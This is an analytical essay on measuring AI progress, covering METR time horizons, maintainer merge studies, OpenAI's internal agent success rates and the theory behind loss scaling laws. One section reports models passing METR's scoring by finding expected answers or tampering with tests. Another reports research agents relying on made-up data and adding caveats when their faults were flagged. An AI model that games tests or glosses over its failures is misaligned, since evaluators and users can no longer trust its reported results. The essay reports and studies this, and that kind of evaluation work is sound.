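In software, researchers can check the gap directly by asking the people who would have to use the code. In August 2025, METR published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then judged whether a maintainer could merge the code, meaning accept it into the project, and found none that was ready. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that even the passing attempts needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

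The model did some useful work on those tasks, although it scores zero under a strict standard. Its success rate should be counted as 38% if someone is available to finish the job, and as zero otherwise.

In a larger METR study in 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks and decided whether they would merge them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, for reasons including code quality and broken conventions, as *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) also notes. METR accounted for the maintainers' strictness by mixing in human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, so a raw rejection rate would have made the AI systems look worse than they were. Unlike human contributors, the systems also had no chance to respond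 to reviewers' comments.

On average, the share that maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. It also rose about 10 points a year more slowly, though METR called that finding only suggestive. This is some evidence against the messiness result. If the finding holds up, benchmark scores overstate both how good the systems are and how fast they are improving.

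### Work that needs judgement

For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations professionally, considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On the tasks that programs can score, Kinniment and colleagues again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluations, said the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

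A score of zero across the whole set shows how models perform now, but not whether they are improving. Models might be getting better quickly at designing evaluations and still fall short of the standard, just as GPT-3 improved at arithmetic before it got any sums right. METR would need a finer scale than "useful" or "not useful" to detect that kind of progress.

Two other experiments come closer to real research. In one, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team that included Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of poor or made-up data. When their own automated reviews found faults, they added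 caveats instead of changing course. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures are informative because the agents stopped early, which is different from running out of ability on a long task. It is not clear that agents with higher scores on well-defined tasks would stop early less often.

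METR's other experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, to compare what agents and people have to spend for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, a figure that METR considers very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People were cheaper than the best model once the budget passed $3,300. Success is easy to measure in this contest, so a lack of checkable feedback can't explain the modest gains. However, the agents started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, which presumably left few easy savings.

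### Success rates inside OpenAI

None of these tests measures how often AI succeeds at the jobs people give it. OpenAI has published such figures for its own researchers, most recently in the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Human time the task would need | Estimated success, March 2026 | Estimated success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

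OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates from internal records of how its researchers use coding agents. The tasks were whatever researchers chose to delegate, not a fixed test, so the figures are realistic but hard to compare from month to month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

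Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

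When success rates differ this much between types of task, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in ability. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of the monitoring tasks with a 79% success rate and the coding tasks with a 25% success rate, the overall rate would be 52%. If they came to trust the agents more and made three quarters of the requests coding tasks, it would drop to 38.5% with the same agents. The overall rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers learn which requests fail and stop making them.

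OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful even at these success rates. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the agents, so they shouldn't carry much weight. But they show why a low rate of unaided success is a poor measure of usefulness. A failed attempt wastes little time if a researcher can spot the failure quickly.

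Longer time horizons can overstate gains in usefulness for work that is hard to check. Kwa writes in the METR note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling an AI's time horizon does not double how much work people can hand over. An AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

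### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using company data, that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth. From OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026), its November follow-up, and a similar Google chart covering one period, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for faulty tools and for unclear or impossible requests from researchers.

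For comparison, he converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. Among models that METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index. The converted horizon is 33 times as long as the real one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than it would have if METR's trend had continued.

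If real horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but grow at the same rate, they are five doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, real ability would always arrive 20 months later than forecast. If real horizons also grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year and the benchmark trend stops being useful.

Naam has a strong case on the level. The merge studies and the messiness scores point the same way .

 

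The factor of 33 is probably too high. It implies a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours, which METR never measured. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The human times also differ. METR timed skilled newcomers, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI estimated how long its own researchers, who know the code, would take, that alone could explain much of the gap.

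His claim about the rate is much weaker. Google's data cover a single period and can't show a rate, so the claim depends on four months at one company. It also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. The figures in the next table come from placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month.

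| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 hours | 18 hours | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages give a doubling time of three months at a 50% success rate and nineteen months at 80%. At 50%, real horizons grew faster than the 207-day trend but somewhat more slowly than METR's latest estimate. At 80%, they hardly grew, as Naam says. The October figure also matches his 16 minutes, but he used a different method and the agreement is partly luck.

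The results differ because the curve became flatter between March and October. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March but by only 0.46 in October. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which raises the 20% horizon quickly and slows the growth of the 80% horizon. The table is not a sound basis for forecasting, because two points per month are too few to test the shape of the curve and the 80% values lie far below the two-hour tasks used to estimate them. It does show that the same agents can have slow growth at 80% and fast growth at 50%.

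The 80% horizon on METR's own tasks also hardly moved between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who looked only at those two models could have concluded that progress on reliable work had stopped, but a few months later Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours. Four flat months in OpenAI's data are not much stronger evidence that progress has stopped.

The changing mix of requests adds doubt, because researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work, even at the same length. This would hold down the measured success rate most where it was already high. Naam may still be right that real progress is slower. The maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench code weakly suggest this too, and neither dataset rules it out. OpenAI could test for slower progress by keeping a random sample of its researchers' requests from March and giving them to each new model, with the same people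 judging the results.

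## How each fit has held up on later results

Naam's claim that real progress is slow depends on four months of data from one company. Loss laws and the horizon trend have both been tested over longer periods, although many of those tests were less strict than they look.

### What makes a test fair

An out-of-sample test is informative only if the forecast could have failed it. The forecaster has to fix the formula, its constants and the quantity to measure before the result exists. Loss has to be measured on the same text as in the original fit, and time horizons on the same tasks. Failed predictions also have to be reported, since a developer that publishes only its successes will appear to have a perfect method.

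The result also has to lie far enough beyond the data to reveal a wrong curve. Suppose DeepMind's 2022 constants are exactly right, and a developer has two small runs that used 1/100,000 and 1/10,000 of Chinchilla's compute. Their losses would be 3.14 and 2.71. A power law with no constant for the irreducible loss can pass exactly through both points, and the table shows the result of extending it to larger runs.

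| Compute, relative to the larger of the two runs | True loss | Power law without a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.40 | 2.33 |
| 100 times | 2.19 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 times | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 times | 1.94 | 1.50 |

The wrong formula is off by 3% at ten times the compute, which a developer might attribute to noise. At 10,000 times the compute, it is off by 0.44 nats, more than the gain from the last hundredfold increase in compute.

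### Losses predicted in advance

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an extrapolation of that length. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute plus a constant to the losses of models trained the same way as GPT-4 with at most 10,000 times less compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the large run began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

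OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss is the best single result in favour of loss laws, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. They can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI published neither the fitted constants nor GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also announced the prediction together with the outcome, so outsiders don't know whether earlier predictions had missed.

The same report describes a harder prediction about how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. OpenAI based the prediction on models trained with at most 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and sorted the problems into groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

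Other developers have had similar success forecasting loss. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) that small runs had accurately forecast the loss of models with up to 1,000 times their compute. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues used runs that took 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That is about 32 times as much text as the usual rule recommends for a model of that size. The result matters because many developers now train on far more text than the rule recommends.

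In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used training runs of up to 10²² FLOP to calculate that the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have 402 billion parameters. It then built one with 405 billion. The close match doesn't confirm the calculation, because Meta trained no models of other sizes on that budget. Meta also predicted the model's score on a set of school science questions. That prediction could be checked against the actual score, and it was slightly too low.

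Failures are harder to find, partly because developers have little reason to publish them. The clearest is the 2020 advice on dividing compute between parameters and text, which failed as soon as DeepMind trained models to test it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 laws to them. Predictions were generally most accurate when the small models were close in size to the target, and the random starting point of a run made a considerable difference. In the refits of DeepMind's own runs, predictions also got worse the further they were extrapolated. An accurate 10,000-fold extrapolation is therefore possible, but probably only if the developer keeps the training recipe consistent at every size.

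A small error in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in compute. With the 2022 constants, a forecast within 1% of Chinchilla's loss could still be off by 0.02 nats, and a developer would need about 1.7 times the compute to lower the loss by that much. Near the loss floor, a forecast can therefore be almost exact in nats and still be a poor guide to how much was gained by using more compute.

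Hardly any developer of leading models now publishes a fit of this kind, so most of the public evidence is two or more years old. OpenAI's November 2026 chart of its own losses is a partial exception, and the blogger Zvi notes in *AI #196* that the company called on others to release theirs. But the chart gives release dates rather than compute, so its break in early 2026 shows that the trend over time failed but doesn't test any loss law. A developer could give the public a real test by publishing its fit before a large run and the final loss afterwards.

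### Revisions of the doubling time

METR has published much more about horizons, including every revision. The table separates changes due to using different tasks from changes due to starting the trend line at a later date.

| Estimate | Doubling time, with some 95% intervals | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, TH1 | 207 days (166 to 240) | The original fit: 170 tasks, models from 2019 to April 2025 |
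| January 2026, TH1, models since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | Newer models |
| January 2026, TH1, models since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | Later start |
| January 2026, TH1, models since 2024 | 109 days | Later start |
| January 2026, TH1.1, models since 2019 | 196 days | 228 tasks, with old estimates for the three oldest models |
| January 2026, TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 228 tasks, later start |
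| January 2026, TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 228 tasks, later start |
| November 2026, TH1.1 and TH2 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | Much longer tasks, newer models, corrected statistics |

Most of the drop in doubling time from 196 to 89 days comes from the choice of starting date. With the old tasks alone, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time to 109 days. The new suite, which METR ran on fewer models, accounts for the remaining 20 days, about a quarter of the change on a logarithmic scale. The speed-up was therefore already visible in TH1, though only in a trend fitted to few models. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months, based on only six points.

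For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The removed and altered tasks were mostly confusing, badly scored or easy to pass by cheating. The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. An error that differs between old and recent models in this way changes the slope of the trend. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

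METR points out that the new estimate of the rate since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 keeps most of the old ones, so one would expect a much smaller change.

METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, but this explains little of the change in trend. GPT-4o and o3 scored somewhat higher with Vivaria on the original tasks, but the three models that METR ran on both systems had almost the same horizons on the new tasks.

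METR's published figure in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, later reported that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, an error that makes the November estimate look like a confirmation.

### The 2025 trend against later models

How well would a forecaster have done by taking METR's 2025 result at face value? Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, 273 days later, so the predicted horizon is

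60 × 2^(273/207) = 150 minutes

The prediction rises to 190 minutes by the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. METR's estimates were 320 minutes and about 12 hours. The next table adds two later models and both ends of the faster range METR had mentioned. It dates Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to May 2026, when METR added it to the chart.

| Model | 207-day doubling | Five-month doubling | Three-month doubling | METR's estimate |
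|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 14 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 hours | 7.3 hours | 28 hours | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 hours | 13 hours | 68 hours | about a working week |

The last estimate comes from the longer TH2 tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported it second-hand, citing The Information. If a working week is 40 hours, the 207-day trend was too low by a factor of six after 18 months.

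The seven-month trend's failure became clear later than these rows suggest, because the result depends on which model the trend line starts from. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a TH1.1 horizon of 121 minutes, already above the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 207-day doubling from o3 gives 4.2 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6, both within METR's intervals for those models (2.8 to 12 hours and 5 to 66 hours). In February 2026, noise could still have explained the gap between the trend and the measurements. That explanation became much weaker with Mythos Preview, for which the line from o3 gives 7.4 hours.

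All four results fall within the range of three to five months, but this is only limited support because the forecasts from the two ends of the range differ by a factor of more than five by the time of Astra.

Several people made forecasts before the results, and some predicted too much progress and others too little. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

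In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent, faster pace was real. A month later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If Astra's horizon is about a working week, the horizon had already passed her year-end forecast by September.

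*AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast of accelerating growth, overshot, whereas the 2025 exponential undershot. As Naam recounts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, *AI 2027* charted a fast scenario in which AI systems would by now be completing software tasks that take people months. On METR's tasks, they have reached about a week. Errors of this size are unsurprising for a quantity that can multiply by ten in a year, but a planner who had relied on either curve would have been badly wrong.

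### How much an adjustable rate rules out

A change in the growth rate is evidence against a single exponential, which would have about the same doubling time in every period, apart from noise. The averages below are rough because they use only the first and last models in each period.

| Period | Change in horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 days |
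| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2023 to 2025) | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 (2025 to 2026) | 60 minutes to 12 hours | 97 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 12 hours to a working week | 121 days |

A single line through all four periods fits none of them well. Two lines that meet somewhere in 2024 fit better, and a curve that bends gradually upwards might too. The last row covers fewer than two doublings, which is too few to show which is right. A factor-of-two error in one horizon would change its doubling time to 77 or 284 days.

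If forecasters can refit the line after each release and choose where it begins, the claim that horizons grow exponentially rules out very little, because almost any smoothly rising curve looks straight over a short enough stretch of a logarithmic chart. The claim still excludes a plateau and linear growth, and the record since 2025 counts against both. But most people who use the chart want a date, which depends on the growth rate, and refitting can change that rate. Balmer's formula for hydrogen, by contrast, earned its reputation by keeping the same constant for 28 years.

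The trend would be easier to test if METR or someone else fixed a predicted growth rate now and did not revise it. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, a 110-day doubling time gives about 400 hours a year later, and a 207-day doubling time gives about 136. METR's intervals often run from half the estimate to twice it, so one model measured in September 2027 might not distinguish between these rates, whose predictions would differ only about threefold. After two years the predictions would differ almost ninefold, and a result would clearly distinguish between them.

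### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Models' horizons reached the longest tasks in the suite before METR could add longer ones. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Shashwat Goel pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. A developer that trained on similar problems could therefore raise its model's measured horizon substantially, perhaps without intending to.

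TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped narrow the interval for Opus 4.5. The interval's upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

A few tasks still had a large effect on Opus 4.6's horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had never passed a RE-Bench task that involves training a small chat model, and Opus 4.6 passed it every time. On the small scaling-law problem, the success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 86% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores look legitimate. METR suspects that the model is good at optimisation problems, of which RE-Bench has several.

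METR's fitting method had also inflated the highest estimates. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting program penalised steep slopes (a form of regularisation), which made every success curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve gives a strong model a longer horizon. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and each doubling of task length lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at 9.9 hours. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.5, it reaches 50% at 13.7 hours. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

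Even with the corrected method, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed a few of these trivial tasks, which flattened the curve. Changing those failures to successes made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

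METR then tried other curves. Some gave every model the same slope, some allowed a small chance of failure even on trivial tasks, and some followed the data without a fixed formula. Across these curves, the 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Compared with the standard fit, reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by as much as 35%, which is just over half a doubling, or about two months of progress at the recent rate.

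Errors in the human times probably also inflate the top of the scale. METR found that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the longest recorded times tend to be partly the result of overestimation. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It estimated that correcting the errors would shorten the leading horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Capping all tasks at eight hours shortened those horizons by only 10 to 15%.

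ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts is about as large but goes in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall. None of these corrections makes the prediction of 190 minutes for Opus 4.6 accurate, since even the private tasks alone give a horizon more than twice that long.

By May 2026 the suite could no longer give an upper limit. METR reported Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours, and now warns on its page of estimates that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excited reaction online, including claims that AI was "taking off", to a result that METR had called noisy. A lower limit of 16 hours is enough to reject a prediction of 4 or 7 hours, but not to distinguish a doubling time of four months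 from one of three.

Saturation also affects which models appear on the chart. METR publishes a model's horizon once it is confident in the estimate, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without one. METR gives limited capacity as the main reason. But when tasks are too easy, the strongest models are the hardest to measure, so these gaps could hide the steepest part of the trend.

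### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

Some models pass METR's scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the test. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people check the ones it flags. The way METR scored cheating made little difference when cheating was rare. But for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the suspect runs. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

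The highest and lowest of those estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, which is over two and a half years of progress at one doubling every 207 days. A strict evaluator would count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, because the user did not get the work, but such a run does not show that the model was unable to do the task honestly. Counting these runs as failures may therefore understate what the model could do, while counting them as successes credits it with work it never did. Adding more tasks would not resolve this, because the right scoring depends on what the horizon is supposed to measure.

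Loss largely avoids this problem because next-token prediction has no scoring program for a model to exploit. However, if test text leaks into the training data, loss on that text can fall without any improvement in ability. OpenAI measured loss on private code to guard against this.

### What the longer tasks repair

The November suite, TH2, adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in TH1.1. With these tasks, METR could again measure the best models without reaching the suite's ceiling, and Kinniment and colleagues could estimate a doubling time using models whose time horizons TH1.1 had only bounded. Their estimate of 3.6 months lies between METR's January figures of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was evidently not just an artefact of the last few tasks in the old suite, but there is no sign in the new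 estimate that growth has continued to speed up.

The post about tenfold annual growth predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown has not appeared so far, though the predicted period has a year left.

TH2 worsens a weakness of TH1.1, in which METR relied on estimated human times for most of the longest tasks. Timing people on tasks that take weeks is even slower and more expensive, and Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. If those estimates tended to be too high, the calculated doubling time would be too short.

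### Other measures of progress

A separate data series could show whether the faster pace comes from AI progress or from METR's tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a poor candidate because its 70-day doubling time came largely from bad estimates of how long the easy problems take. The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited because it does not depend on how long tasks take people. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Under Naam's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

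That is close to METR's 3.6 months and moderately supports the faster rate. The rule of thumb comes from METR's own horizons, so the match is only partly independent evidence, and the rule may not hold for models beyond the range in which it was found.

A related time-horizon measure has already exceeded its forecast. *Think Fast* estimated horizons for models that must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, it gave a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later study by the same team, put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Astra could do nearly all the tasks, so the team's estimate is imprecise, but even its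 lower end is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, a sharper acceleration than any of these. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons had sped up in proportion, their doubling time would have halved to two months or less, but the public trend shows no such change.

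The difference may come from which models are counted. Zvi notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He says that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer. If he is right, the acceleration will appear on the public chart when those models or their successors come out, but outsiders can't check it until then. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the grounds that it was proprietary and could help competitors.

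## Theories that would explain each curve

Outsiders who can't inspect the latest models could still extend a curve with some confidence if they knew why it has its shape. A good explanation would derive both the curve's form and its slope from quantities measured independently of the curve. Bohr's model of hydrogen met that standard. Deriving only the form is much weaker evidence for an explanation, because many mechanisms produce a power law or an exponential. Researchers have derived the form of the loss curve in several ways, and one derivation also predicts a slope from measurements of the text. For time horizons, they have models of how success falls as tasks get longer, but none that predicts the doubling time.

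### Where a power law in loss could come from

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. An image or a passage of text consists of a great many values, but realistic ones vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie close to a surface with a modest number of dimensions, d. Roughly speaking, a model with N parameters can divide that surface into about N patches and fit a simple function to each. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the function is a sloping plane, its error shrinks as the square of that width, and the loss shrinks as the square of the error:

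excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

With 12 dimensions, the exponent is 0.33, and increasing the parameters tenfold leaves 46% of the excess loss. Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data generated by a random "teacher" network, which let them vary the number of dimensions. They measured the dimension and the exponent separately, and the relationship between them matched the formula.

The theory is harder to test on real text, partly because the exponent is disputed. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which implies about 12 dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues, who did not fit a constant for the irreducible loss, estimated 0.076, which implies about 53. A measured dimension could therefore match one estimate and contradict the other. Image classifiers provide some further support for the theory. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that merging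 an image collection's categories into broader ones did not change the exponent for data, as one would expect if the exponent depended on the images rather than the task.

Michaud and colleagues, as Barkeshli and colleagues recount, instead assume that predicting text takes many separate skills, that the i-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to i^(−c), and that models learn the most common skills first. A model with m skills fails on the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is proportional to m^(−(c−1)). If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameters, the parameter exponent is c − 1.

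To match the exponent of 0.34 from the 2022 fit, c would have to be 1.34. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, a power law with c close to 1. That value would make the predicted exponent nearly zero, so the skills can't simply be words. Skills subtler than words are hard to count, and without a count, c can only be inferred by adding one to the measured exponent.

Kernel and random-feature models lead to a similar calculation. They are simplified networks that learn only how to combine a fixed set of features, so mathematicians can often solve them exactly. Each feature accounts for some share of the variation in the data. If the shares, ranked from largest to smallest, follow a power law, then the total share that a model misses also falls as a power law as the model grows. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) explains that such data have no natural cutoff, so adding a feature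 always helps a little. The paper also links the steepness of the power law to the dimension of the data surface, which suggests that this account and the geometric one partly describe the same thing.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, brought this approach closer to language. Their model predicts each token from the one before it, using fixed random embeddings of limited width. They derived its loss from that width, the vocabulary size and the steepness of Zipf's law, and the derived curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. But their model is much simpler than a working language model, which uses many earlier tokens and learns its own features, including ones for grammar and meaning.

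Superposition is a way for a network to store more features than it has dimensions. A network of width m represents each feature as a direction in m-dimensional space, where at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. Language models represent many more features than that, so the directions overlap and each feature interferes slightly with the others. The average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

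Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compressed and then recovered up to 10,240 features, and they controlled how much the features overlapped. When the network stored only the most common features, the loss exponent was about c − 1, as in the skills account. When it stored nearly all of them with overlap, the loss was inversely proportional to width for a wide range of distributions of feature frequency, including some that did not follow a power law.

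Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of openly available language models and found strong overlap and a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. That is close to the predicted value of 1, though about two error margins below it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the measurements cover only the last layer and do not identify what causes the loss to fall in the network as a whole. A better test would change the width or feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

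### Fixed exponents of one third

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extended the superposition account to depth and training time. They propose that exponents are the same for nearly all text and all current language models, and that data and architecture change only the constants in front of them. With m for the width and ℓ for the number of layers, their formula is

L = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

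The term for depth assumes that different layers make separate attempts at reducing the same errors, so that their mistakes average out. The one-third power of the data comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As a model assigns more probability to the right token, softmax makes the training signal fade, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. In ordinary pretraining each step uses new text, so the amount of data grows in proportion to training time.

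The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ. At the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, each as the cube root of the parameters, so the parameter exponent is also one third. The formula for the compute exponent then gives

ab/(a+b) = (1/3 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/6 = 0.167

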